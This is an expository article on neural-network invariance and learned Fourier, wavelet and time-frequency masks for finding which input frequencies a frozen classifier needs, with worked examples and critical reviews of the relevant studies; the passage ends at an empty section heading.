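# Invariance and symmetry in the loss as a way to learn what a neural network depends on

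## Transformations, invariance and what it means for a network to depend on something

A neural network is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not alter its output. For example, an image classifier that returns the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image is invariant to mirroring on that photograph. Researchers can search for changes that do not affect a trained network's output, to learn what information the network does not need. They can also choose a change beforehand and train or design a network to be invariant to it, which alters the information the network has to work with. Both approaches use a few definitions from machine learning, signal processing and algebra.

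### Classifiers and their loss

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. In most neural classifiers the last step is the softmax function. The earlier layers produce one real number per class. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

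A loss function turns the output and the correct label into a single number, which is low when the output is good. Training means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so as to bring down the average loss over many labelled examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts cross-entropy among the most commonly used losses for classification. Its general formula is a sum over all classes. The label, however, has a one in the place of the true class and zeros everywhere else, so only one term survives, as Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains:

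loss = −log(probability given to the true class)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for the true class gives a loss of 0.22, a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

An unchanged loss is therefore a weaker condition than an unchanged output. Suppose a network is given a picture of a cat and assigns probability 0.4 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.3 to "fox". After the picture is changed, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05. The loss is 0.92 both times, but the predicted class has changed from cat to dog. The loss can also change while the predicted class stays the same. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the prediction is still correct. Anyone claiming invariance therefore needs to specify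 whether the loss, the output or the predicted class stayed the same.

### The frequencies in an image

Many of the transformations in this field act on the frequencies in an image and only indirectly on its pixels. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and the inverse transform adds the waves up to recover the original exactly. Each wave has a frequency (how often it repeats), an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall).

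A row of four brightness values, 8, 4, 4 and 4, is enough to show the procedure. Their average is 5. Subtracting it leaves the sum of a slow wave, which completes one cycle across the row, and a fast wave, which changes sign from one value to the next.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow wave | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Fast wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
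| Sum | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

We find the size of each wave by comparing the signal with it. For the fast wave, we alternate the signs of the samples and average them, which gives (8 − 4 + 4 − 4)/4 = 1. Rebuilding the signal without the fast wave gives 7, 5, 3, 5, which is smoother, and rebuilding it without the slow wave gives 6, 4, 6, 4. A Fourier mask is a set of multipliers, one for each component. The mask (1, 1, 0) deletes the fast wave, and (1, 1, ½) would halve it.

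Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its amplitude. If the slow wave shifts by a quarter of a cycle, it becomes 0, 2, 0, −2, and the row becomes 6, 6, 6, 2. The amplitudes are all unchanged, but the row now has one dark sample at the end instead of one bright sample at the start. A mask whose multipliers are all zero or positive alters amplitudes without shifting the surviving waves.

In an image, each wave is a pattern of stripes with a direction as well as a spacing. Low spatial frequencies carry the coarse layout and high ones the fine detail. Nayar (2022), in *Image Processing II*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, demonstrates this on a photograph of a Rubik's cube. Removing the high frequencies blurs the picture, while removing the low ones erases the areas of constant brightness and leaves edges and corners. Another picture in the notes combines the low frequencies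 of a portrait of Marilyn Monroe with the high frequencies of a portrait of Albert Einstein. A viewer sees mostly Einstein from close up and Monroe from far away.

The notes also show that the phases carry much of what makes an image recognisable. The portrait of Monroe is unrecognisable if one keeps its amplitudes and sets all phases to zero, but she is clearly visible if one keeps the phases and replaces the amplitudes with averages from other natural images. Deleting a frequency removes both its amplitude and its phase, so a drop in accuracy afterwards does not show which of the two the network was using.

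### Groups, orbits and equivariance

Some collections of transformations form a group. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) introduces the idea with the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Performing two of these in succession gives another rotation in the set, the rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing, and for each rotation the set contains one that undoes it. The formal definition also requires associativity, which means that the way three successive transformations are bracketed doesn't affect the result. The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group's transformations can turn it into. Under these four rotations, the orbit of a picture of the Mona Lisa consists of four pictures, one upright and three rotated.

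Let gx stand for the result of applying the transformation g to the input x. A function f is invariant under the group if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every g in the group and every x. A face recogniser with this property returns the same name for all four Mona Lisas. A function is equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the matching change on the output side. A network that locates the sitter's left eye ought to be equivariant: when the picture turns, the coordinates in its output should turn too. In that case g moves pixels while g′ moves a pair of numbers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, note that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g′ does nothing.

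Some useful transformations do not belong to a group. Lee and colleagues point out that cropping does not, because no later operation can recover the part of the picture outside the crop. A Fourier mask that contains a zero cannot be undone either. The masked row 7, 5, 3, 5 could have come from 8, 4, 4, 4 or from any other row that differs from 8, 4, 4, 4 only in the fast wave. The equation f(Tx) = f(x) still makes sense for a single irreversible transformation T, and studies of frequency often use "invariance" and even "symmetry" in this looser sense. Theorems about groups do not automatically apply to invariance in this sense.

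### Three senses of dependence

Saying that a network depends on fine detail or low frequencies can mean that its output is sensitive to them, that they are sufficient for its performance, or that they are necessary for its performance.

Sensitivity concerns small changes. A common measure is the squared gradient, which is the square of how fast the output changes as one input value moves slightly. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes this measure and warns that it explains variation in the output, not the output itself. For a car detector, it shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car now. The gradient can even be zero for the only input a network uses. For example, if a detector outputs 1 whenever brightness exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, its gradient at a brightness of 50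 is zero.

Sufficiency and necessity concern keeping or removing a whole part of the input. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both for a set S of input features. To test sufficiency, one keeps the features in S at their actual values, draws the others at random from a reference distribution, and averages the network's output. S is sufficient if this average is within a chosen tolerance of the original output. S is necessary if randomising S and keeping the rest brings the average output close to what the network gives when every feature is random, so that the remaining features carry no useful information by themselves. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) uses a weaker definition of necessity for time series, requiring only that removing the part changes the prediction.

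Part of an image can be sufficient for a network's answer without being necessary. Suppose a network labels an animal a zebra if it finds either the right outline or the right stripes. In a photograph that shows both, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the network can still use one if the other is removed. If the network required both, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient. So if an experimenter keeps only one part of an image and the network performs as well as before, the network can work from that part, but it may be able to work from others too.

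*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which a part is sufficient only if every input that contains it receives the same label. Deletion sufficiency requires only that the label stay the same when everything else is removed. The word "great" passes the deletion test for a positive film review but fails the strict test, because "not great" contains it. In nine of the ten datasets of text, proteins and molecules that Weinbauer and colleagues examined, some complete inputs were contained in others with a different label, so no classifier that fits those labels can have strictly sufficient explanations for every input. Images of a fixed size avoid this problem because one complete image is never a proper part of another. Every such image therefore has a strictly sufficient part, though that part may be the whole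 image. Experiments that delete frequencies and check the result test deletion sufficiency.

The results of all these tests also depend on how the experimenter removes a part. Replacing it with zeros, averages or random draws can give different results. An altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it for reasons unrelated to the missing part.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured roughly how necessary each kind of visual cue is to a network. They suppressed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its original accuracy the network kept. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, kept 80% when a smoothing filter weakened the texture. It kept only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, while human participants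 kept 76% on the shuffled images. An influential earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that such networks favour texture. It showed networks hybrid images, with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and recorded which class they chose. Burgert and colleagues object that this choice may only show which cue is more conspicuous, and that a network can rely heavily on a cue even if it chooses the other when the two conflict. The objection seems sound, but their 80% needs some care too, because the smoothing filter, at almost the same setting, left about half of the high-frequency energy in a sample of 800 images. The networks could therefore still use a good deal of texture.

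### Where invariance can come from

Invariance is a relation between a transformation and a network, and an experimenter can bring it about by adjusting the transformation, the network's weights or its architecture.

When a network is frozen, its weights stay fixed and only the transformation T can change. The experimenter searches for a T that alters the inputs as much as possible while keeping the loss on Tx close to the loss on x. The search has to favor large alterations because a T that does nothing preserves the loss perfectly. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) carried out such a search with a learned Fourier mask in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*. The result shows what an existing network can do without in its inputs.

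The second place is the training loss. Here the experimenter chooses T in advance and adjusts the weights, using either data augmentation (training on transformed copies of the inputs with their labels unchanged) or an invariance penalty (an extra loss term that grows with the difference between f(Tx) and f(x)). The ordinary loss has to stay in the objective, because a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly invariant but useless. This approach tests whether a network can learn the task without relying on the information that T disturbs. It does not describe the network that training without T would have produced. The resulting symmetry is also soft, meaning that training encourages it but does not guarantee it, so the experimenter has to measure how invariant the network became.

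The architecture is the third place. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein describe built-in symmetry as a restriction on the set of functions from which training can choose, and one that can make learning more efficient when data are scarce. The simplest construction takes any function h and averages it over the orbit of the input, which for quarter turns means

F(x) = ¼ [h(x) + h(gx) + h(ggx) + h(gggx)],

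with g the rotation by 90 degrees. Rotating x only changes the order of the four terms, so F is invariant whatever h is and whatever weights it contains. Group convolution, a more flexible construction, gives equivariant layers with the same kind of guarantee. The question in this case is how well a network can perform when it has no access to a distinction at all. For some tasks the answer is badly: a digit reader with this symmetry cannot separate a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down, however many examples it trains on.

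## Finding the frequencies a frozen network needs

Karantzas and colleagues used gradient descent to find which spatial frequencies a trained classifier needs. Their method tunes a separate multiplier for every frequency component of an image, all at the same time, and looks for the smallest multipliers that keep the frozen network's loss unchanged. Another approach is to delete frequencies band by band and measure the classifier's accuracy, but the experimenter then has to choose the bands, and a band that looks dispensable on its own may matter once another has been removed.

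### Learning the mask

The procedure starts with ordinary training. Once the network Φ has learned its classification task, the experimenters freeze its weights and put a new layer in front of it. The only adjustable numbers in this layer are the entries of a Fourier mask M. The layer takes the Fourier transform of an image x, multiplies each component by the matching entry of M, and transforms the result back into an altered image x̄ of the same size. The frozen network then classifies x̄. Gradient descent adjusts M, and nothing else, to minimise

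Σ exp([L(Φ(x̄), y) − L(Φ(x), y)]²) + λ‖M‖

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label, and the sum runs over the images. The norm ‖M‖ measures the size of the mask. Karantzas and colleagues used the sum of the absolute values of the mask's entries, which tends to drive many of them to zero. The number λ sets how heavily a larger mask is penalized relative to a change in the loss.

If the loss on an image doesn't change, the image contributes exp(0) = 1, the lowest possible value. The table below gives the contribution for larger changes, using an image whose true class originally had a probability of 0.9.

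| Rise in loss | New probability of the true class | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 54.6 |

When the change doubles from 1 to 2, the excess over 1 grows about 31-fold, whereas a plain squared difference would grow only fourfold. One image with a change of 2 adds more to the loss than 5,000 images with a change of 0.1 combined. A mask shared by many images therefore has to keep any frequency the network badly needs for even a few of them, so the mask is closer to the union of the frequencies needed for each image than to their average.

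Because the change in loss is squared, the method penalizes a fall as much as a rise of the same size. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of about 3, and a mask removes some misleading detail and brings the loss down to 1. The penalty for this improvement is also 54.6. The method therefore searches for frequencies that reproduce the network's behaviour, including its errors, rather than those that would make it most accurate.

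The norm term rules out the trivial solution, a mask of ones that changes nothing. With the norm term alone, the solution would be a mask of zeros, which erases every image. The row 8, 4, 4, 4 from the earlier example consists of an average, a slow wave and a fast wave. If a frozen network uses only the slow wave and λ = 0.2, the objective is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for the mask (1, 1, 1) and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for (0, 1, 0), which removes everything the network does not use. Deleting the slow wave too would remove the last 0.2, but if the loss then rose by 1, the total would be 2.72.

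The best mask may still weaken a wave that the network uses. If halving the slow wave raises the loss by 0.01, the mask (0, ½, 0) has a total of 1.01 + 0.1 = 1.11, which is lower than the total for (0, 1, 0). With λ = 0.01, keeping the wave at full strength gives the lower total, 1.01 rather than 1.015. An entry of one half therefore does not mean that a component matters half as much as one with an entry of one. The number of frequencies that survive also depends on λ, so "the frequencies the network needs" means the frequencies that remain at a particular value of λ.

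Karantzas and colleagues learned their masks on validation images, which the network had not trained on, because they wanted the smallest set of frequencies that preserves the network's ability to generalise. A network can fit its training images partly through details peculiar to those images, and a mask learned on them might have to keep such details. However, they also measured the network's accuracy with each mask on the same validation images used to learn it, so the accuracies below do not show how well a mask works on other images.

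### Five networks and their masks

Karantzas and colleagues used greyscale versions of 6,644 images from five classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. They trained their main network, a fairly small convolutional network called VGG11, under five regimes. The first used the greyscale images without further changes. The second was adversarial training, which uses images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. These perturbations came from projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change small. The other three regimes used random rescaling (by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5), random shifts (by up to 0.4 of the width or height) and random rotations (by up to half a turn). A second architecture, ResNet18, gave qualitatively similar results.

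Karantzas and colleagues searched over candidate values and chose λ = 0.2 for masks over the whole validation set. To compare the masks, they divided the grid of frequencies into rings, which group waves of similar fineness, and wedges, which group waves of similar direction. According to the paper's preprint, they took the square root of the sum of the squared mask entries in each ring or wedge and subtracted the same quantity for the plainly trained network.

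| Training | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Shift of the mask compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.56% | 89.20% | – |
| Adversarial | 79.62% | 78.97% | Towards low frequencies |
| Random scales | 86.62% | 86.72% | Towards low frequencies |
| Random translations | 85.86% | 85.35% | Mixed, at low and middle frequencies |
| Random rotations | 68.47% | 68.17% | Towards high frequencies |

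The masks preserve performance on the images used to learn them. The plain network's accuracy drops by 0.36 percentage points, or 7 of 1,934 images. The largest drop, for the adversarially trained network, is about 13 images. These are net figures. Some images may have gone from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong, and accuracy alone does not show how many.

The shift under adversarial training fits a hypothesis from several earlier studies that networks become robust to adversarial perturbations by relying on low frequencies. The other rows show that this pattern does not hold for every kind of augmentation. Rotation training moved the mask the opposite way, and translation training had no clear effect, although Karantzas and colleagues' calculation for a one-layer network had pointed towards low frequencies.

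All the shifts were uneven across directions, so a single scale from low to high frequency does not fully describe them. This unevenness is hardest to interpret for the network trained on rotations. That network could treat all directions alike and have an even mask, but the difference between its mask and the plain network's would still look uneven if the plain network's mask was uneven.

Karantzas and colleagues checked that their mask algorithm gave stable results from run to run, but they trained only five networks, one per regime. Two plainly trained networks with different random starting weights would also have somewhat different masks, and the study does not estimate how different. The networks also differ in accuracy, with the masks preserving 68% for the rotation-trained network and 90% for the plain one, so the comparison does not show which frequencies each network would need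 to reach the same accuracy.

### Masks for single images

If the sum contains only one image, the same procedure gives a mask for that image. Karantzas and colleagues computed such masks, with λ = 0.07, for the validation images that the plain network classified correctly. Each mask kept only a few frequencies. The filtered images looked like patches of texture, and people could not tell what they showed, yet the network classified all of them correctly. Gradient descent had tuned each mask on the same image it was tested on, which makes the perfect accuracy less surprising, but it is still notable that so little of each image was enough. Karantzas and colleagues connect the patterns with the work of Geirhos and colleagues on texture.

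They also tested the reverse by building a complement for every mask, which deletes the frequencies that the mask keeps and passes all the others at full strength. (An entry of the complement is 1 where the learned mask is below 0.00000001, and 0 elsewhere.) People could easily recognise images filtered this way, but the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4%. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that the frequencies a mask keeps are necessary as well as sufficient, although 54.4% is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

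Karantzas and colleagues also tested adversarial versions of the same images, all of which the plain network misclassified. When they filtered each adversarial image with the mask learned on its clean original, the network classified 58.83% of them correctly. That figure comes from the journal version; the preprint had described the filtering as restoring the network's original performance. The researchers take the result as strong evidence that the attack relies mostly on frequencies outside the mask.

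The search that produced each mask used the clean image's correct label and kept the probability of that class high, so the mask may carry information about the correct class. This could explain part of the recovery. Applying a mask from a different image of the same class, or from an image of a different class, would help separate this effect from the removal of the attack. The procedure could not serve as a defence, because it requires the clean image.

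Karantzas and colleagues found that the masks contain information about the class. They trained a linear classifier, which can only weigh and add up its inputs, to predict an image's class from its mask alone. It was right for 83.87% of the held-out test masks. When they shuffled the labels before training, test accuracy fell to 16.42%, roughly the level of guessing. Training accuracy also fell, from 93.22% to 19.50%, so the classifier was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

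They conclude that the essential frequencies are specific to each class. The shuffling test supports a link between mask and class, but the link could come from the photographs as much as from the network, because pictures of one kind of object often have similar frequency content. *Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025) reports that Fourier features of images vary less within a class, and more between classes, than pixel features do. A linear classifier trained on the frequency content of the unmasked images would give a baseline for the 83.87%.

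The single-image masks are also relevant to the low-frequency hypothesis. Across images, the masks for the adversarially trained network tended to have more of their energy in the low bands than those for the plain network. But the masks for the adversarially trained network came from adversarial images and those for the plain network came from clean ones, so either the network or the images could have contributed to the difference.

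### An earlier search over colour and position

In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) looked for changes in colour and position, rather than frequency, that a frozen network ignores. They placed a trainable module in front of a frozen AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. The module multiplies the image's colour values by one matrix, then uses another to shift, stretch, rotate or shear the image. Two small networks generate these matrices from random numbers, so the search produces a family of transformations instead of a single one.

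To push the module towards large changes, Bunne and colleagues measured how far a matrix A moves a set of random unit vectors and used the negative of the average as a loss:

loss(A) = −average of ‖Ax − x‖²

They found it difficult to add this to the classification loss because the two had very different ranges, so each update optimized only one of them. If accuracy on a batch of images fell below the network's original accuracy, the next update reduced the classification loss. Otherwise, it enlarged the transformations. Karantzas and colleagues preserve the loss, but this search preserves only accuracy, so the network's confidence may fall.

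The resulting transformations were mild despite this pressure. The module zoomed out of the picture but never zoomed in strongly, rotated it by no more than a few degrees, and changed the colours only slightly. Bunne and colleagues note that zooming out compresses the image without discarding much information, and they suggest that the colour changes stayed small because the network is highly sensitive to colour.

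In a separate experiment in the same work, Bunne and colleagues rotated images from one class at a time by fixed angles and recorded the network's output. For most classes, the probability of the correct class fell steeply. For a round object such as an orange, it stayed constant at every angle, and for objects with a suitable symmetry, it recovered at 180 degrees. The search could miss these very large rotations because the learned family had to suit images of many classes at once, and the network did not tolerate such rotations for most classes. A Fourier mask for a whole dataset has the same limitation, since it can delete only frequencies that the network needs for hardly any of the images.

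### Wavelets and artificial patterns

Several research groups have developed learned masks to explain individual decisions. These methods go back to two "deletion games" that Fong and Vedaldi proposed for the pixels of an image. One game is to find the smallest deletion that destroys the network's confidence in a class, and the other is to find the largest deletion that leaves that confidence intact. Karantzas and colleagues in effect play the second game with frequencies. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) is a partial exception to the use of learned masks for explanation. It learned binary frequency masks by gradient descent while the network was still training, so the masks shaped the network instead of describing a finished one.

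Every Fourier wave runs across the entire image, so a Fourier mask cannot keep the stripes on an animal while deleting similar stripes from a fence behind it. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation with a position as well as a scale, so a wavelet mask can treat the same pattern differently in different places. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) applied a sparse mask to the wavelet components of an image. Their method, CartoonX, minimises the expected change in a frozen network's output plus λ times the sum of the mask's entries.

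CartoonX replaces the deleted components with random noise whose average and spread match those of the image's own components at the same scale. Unlike setting the components to zero, this tests whether the network's output stays much the same across many different values of them. Kolek and colleagues decided against using an image generator to produce more natural-looking replacements. A generator might always add a car beside a traffic light, and a deleted car would then seem unimportant only because the generator had put it back.

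They also use a toy example to show that the choice of components affects the answer. Suppose a classifier responds to a point's direction from the origin and hardly at all to its distance. A mask over the horizontal and vertical coordinates can't safely delete either one, but for the same classifier, a mask over angle and distance can delete the distance. Likewise, a Fourier mask can be sparse only if a few frequencies can describe what the network depends on, so a mask that keeps many frequencies may mean that waves are the wrong description.

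Masks can create the evidence that the network responds to. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) showed this with a photograph of a barn in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. An unconstrained mask on the photograph's pixels carved the outline of a new barn into the picture, with edges that were not in the original. The network still classified the image as a barn, but the masked image did not show what had led to the original classification. To measure such artefacts, they introduced a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels that appear only after masking divided by the number of edge pixels in the original.

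Their own method, ShearletX, masks the components of a shearlet transform, which is similar to a wavelet transform but represents edges more compactly because it uses elongated patterns in many orientations. Kolek and colleagues prove that, for idealised images with unlimited resolution, a bounded mask on these components cannot create new edges. On 500 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores and ShearletX had low ones, although it ran about five times slower than a method that forces pixel masks to be smooth. The proof does not cover Fourier masks, so some of the texture-like patterns in the single-image experiments of Karantzas and colleagues may be products of the masking rather than patterns the network used in the full photograph.

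### Sound and time series

*FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) documents artefacts of Fourier masking in a recording of a man saying "one". Keeping only the frequencies from 124 to 130 hertz, by setting all other Fourier components to zero, produced oscillations in a stretch of the recording where an ordinary band-pass filter, which fades out neighbouring frequencies gradually, produced none. Sharp cuts in the frequency domain cause such oscillations in any signal, so a network that receives the result reacts to them as well as to the missing frequencies.

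FLEXtime, their remedy, splits a signal into frequency bands with a bank of gradual filters and learns one mask entry per band, with the classifier frozen. For comparison, they built FreqMask, which learns one entry per Fourier component and is therefore closer to the method of Karantzas and colleagues. Unlike that method, FreqMask works on one signal at a time, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring entries, and replaces deleted components with a local average.

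Brüsch and colleagues tested FLEXtime and FreqMask on artificial signals in which they knew the relevant frequencies. They divided the frequency range into 32 regions, and the class depended on which of four particular regions contained a signal. They scored each method on how well it ranked the relevant frequencies above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. FLEXtime scored 0.90 and FreqMask scored 0.10, mainly because FreqMask missed most of the relevant frequencies.

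Brüsch and colleagues attribute FLEXtime's advantage to an easier search over fewer entries. Redundancy among frequencies may also have contributed. Each active region contained 20 neighbouring frequencies, and if a few of them were enough to show that the region was active, optimising for a sparse mask would tend to remove the rest. A sparse mask over individual frequencies can therefore omit some that the network responds to.

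On real data the gap varied. Brüsch and colleagues measured the average probability of the true class after keeping only the 10% of frequencies that a method ranked highest. For spoken digits it was 0.907 with FLEXtime, 0.557 with FreqMask and 0.207 with a random choice. For heartbeat recordings, classified with a transformer, the three figures were 0.868, 0.888 and 0.811. When a random tenth of the frequencies does almost as well as a learned selection, the test is weak evidence of which frequencies matter. For one recording of the word "six", FLEXtime marked both low and high frequencies, but the classifier still recognised the digit from the high ones alone, so some of the marked frequencies were redundant.

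Frequency bands cannot show when in a recording something important happened. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends FLEXtime to transforms that record both time and frequency. Its method, XACT, compares the network's full set of class probabilities before and after masking. This comparison is stricter than the objective of Karantzas and colleagues, which uses only the probability of the true class. XACT also penalizes ragged masks and mask entries where the signal has almost no energy.

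XACT's clearest success was on imitation telephone tones. Each of the 12 keys on a telephone keypad corresponds to a pair of frequencies. Frehr and colleagues placed the pair in one of ten short time frames and added up to four irrelevant tones, which could be just as loud. On average, 97.0% of the two time-frequency cells that XACT ranked highest were correct, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE, which averages over thousands of random masks, and 83.6% for a method that traces the output back through the network's layers. Identifying a key requires both of its tones, so the smallest sufficient set of frequencies is also the complete set of relevant ones, which isn't guaranteed for real signals.

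On recordings of brain activity during sleep and on spoken digits, no method was best on every measure. FreqRISE scored highest when Frehr and colleagues restored the signal piece by piece, starting with the pieces it ranked most important. With part of a sleep recording restored, the average probability of the true class reached 0.95, although the classifier's accuracy on complete recordings was only 80%. Frehr and colleagues warn against taking such scores at face value. If a selection gives the true class a higher probability than the complete signal does, it has changed the network's behaviour, and the squared difference in Karantzas and colleagues' objective would penalise that change.

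All these searches score a mask by what it keeps. L-MAC, introduced in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024), also scores it by what it discards. The method trains a second network to produce a mask over time and frequency from the internal activity of a frozen sound classifier. The training loss falls when the classifier gives its original answer for the kept part of the sound, and also when it doesn't give that answer for the discarded part. After training, the second network can produce a mask for a new recording without a fresh search, and the kept part can be played back as sound. A follow-up, *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024), generates the explanation directly as a waveform, using a transformer-based network for separating sounds, and listeners rated its audio quality higher.

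Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound mixed with background noise. The classifier gave the kept part the same label as the full recording in 42% of cases. The best competing method reached 33%, and most stayed below 15%. Karantzas and colleagues obtained 100% for single images, but they fitted a new mask to every image, while L-MAC had to produce masks for recordings it had not been trained on.

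## What a preserved loss proves about dependence

When a mask leaves the loss unchanged, the frequencies it keeps are enough for the network to reach that loss. Karantzas and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that these frequencies "are effectively the ones used to achieve its performance". This does not follow, because a network can use information it does not need.

### Two interchangeable components

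Suppose an image contains two frequency components with strengths a = 3 and b = 2.9, and the network's score for the correct class is max(a, b). The only other class always scores 0. For each choice of components, the table gives the loss and the value of the masking objective from the previous section.

| Components kept | Score | Loss | Objective with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.049 | 1.40 |
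| a only | 3 | 0.049 | 1.20 |
| b only | 2.9 | 0.054 | 1.20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 | 1.52 |

Either component is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a mask that keeps only a and a mask that keeps only b are almost equally good. If gradient descent starts with both at full strength, the norm penalty pushes both multipliers down. Only a affects the score, so nothing counteracts the penalty on b, and b's multiplier falls to zero. The mask therefore keeps a because of a difference of 0.1 between two nearly interchangeable components.

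A network whose score was just a would produce the same mask, so the mask doesn't show whether a network never uses b or would use it if a were missing. If the score were min(a, b), deleting either component would reduce the score to 0, so the mask would have to keep both.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that can distinguish these cases. It finds a small set of input features that is sufficient for the network's decision, deletes that set, and repeats the search on the remaining features until they no longer support the decision. The paper shows that the search returns every group when a function takes the maximum over several separate groups of features, each just sufficient for the decision. If the function takes the minimum instead, the search returns one set that contains all the groups.

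### Whether the kept frequencies are necessary

When Karantzas and colleagues deleted the frequencies in their single-image masks, accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4%, so they call those frequencies "not only sufficient but also necessary". But the frequencies were not necessary for the 54.4% of images that the network still classified correctly. For the other 45.6%, deleting them changed the answer, so they were necessary in the weak sense. Even then, this is true of the deleted set as a whole and may not be true of any single frequency in it.

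The complement also deletes frequencies that the learned mask had reduced almost to zero. This makes it more striking that 54.4% of images kept their predicted class, but it also makes the failures harder to attribute to the frequencies that the mask kept at high strength. The test recorded only whether the predicted class stayed the same, so the network may have become much less confident about the images that kept theirs. In that case, the deleted frequencies were still necessary for the original loss. Reporting the loss on the complement would settle this.

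Some images could also have kept their label because of a default answer. A network has to assign some class even to a blank image, and images of that class may keep their label after almost any deletion. Weinbauer and colleagues show that some part of an input always passes the deletion test, and that for certain tasks the parts that pass give no information about the classifier. Measuring accuracy on the complement separately for each class would show whether one class accounts for much of the 54.4%.

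Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ran similar tests on pixels with three standard classifiers. On average, about 4% of an image was enough to keep its label. A set of pixels that kept the label, changed it when removed, and reproduced the original confidence took about 53%. Keeping the confidence is evidently very different from keeping the label. In a photograph of a washbasin, a smaller set of pixels gave the correct label a confidence of 0.757, so matching the original 0.6 required adding pixels that lowered the confidence. A mask that preserves the loss may likewise have to keep frequencies that lower confidence in the correct class.

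The same study found that showing a network more of an image can change its answer, even when the part already visible was sufficient for that answer. One network answered "ladybug" when shown either a small set of pixels from a photograph or the whole photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph to the small set changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

### Redundancy in tasks and in networks

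Image classifiers can often recognize what is in a photograph from any one of several parts of it. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into a seven-by-seven grid and searched for small groups of squares that gave a VGG network at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten or fewer of the 49 squares were enough.

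Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, counted sufficient regions that do not overlap. With the same 90% requirement, they found at least two such regions for ResNet-50 in 1,871 of 3,923 photographs, or 48%. When a region only had to produce the original label, the share rose to 92%. The true shares could be higher because the search can miss regions. In a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet-50 labelled "racket", two of the regions contained part of the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts and gave slightly higher confidence, 0.25 against about 0.23. A search that stopped after one region could easily have missed the shorts.

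The tasks are redundant too. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to different bands of spatial frequencies. The networks reached more than 60% accuracy on every band, including 65% on a high-frequency band in which people could not recognise the pictures.

A network trained on complete photographs did not use all their frequencies equally. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the frequencies below 30 cycles per image from the test photographs, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. The task could be solved from either the low or the high frequencies, and the network had mostly learned to use the low ones. But the drop doesn't prove that it ignored the high frequencies in complete photographs, because it had never trained on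 images without the low ones.

Ramesh and colleagues also describe the opposite of redundancy. If a label is 1 exactly when two bits differ, neither bit alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it. Frequencies could combine in the same way, so a band that is useless by itself may still matter to a network that receives the rest of the image.

### Confidence on meaningless fragments

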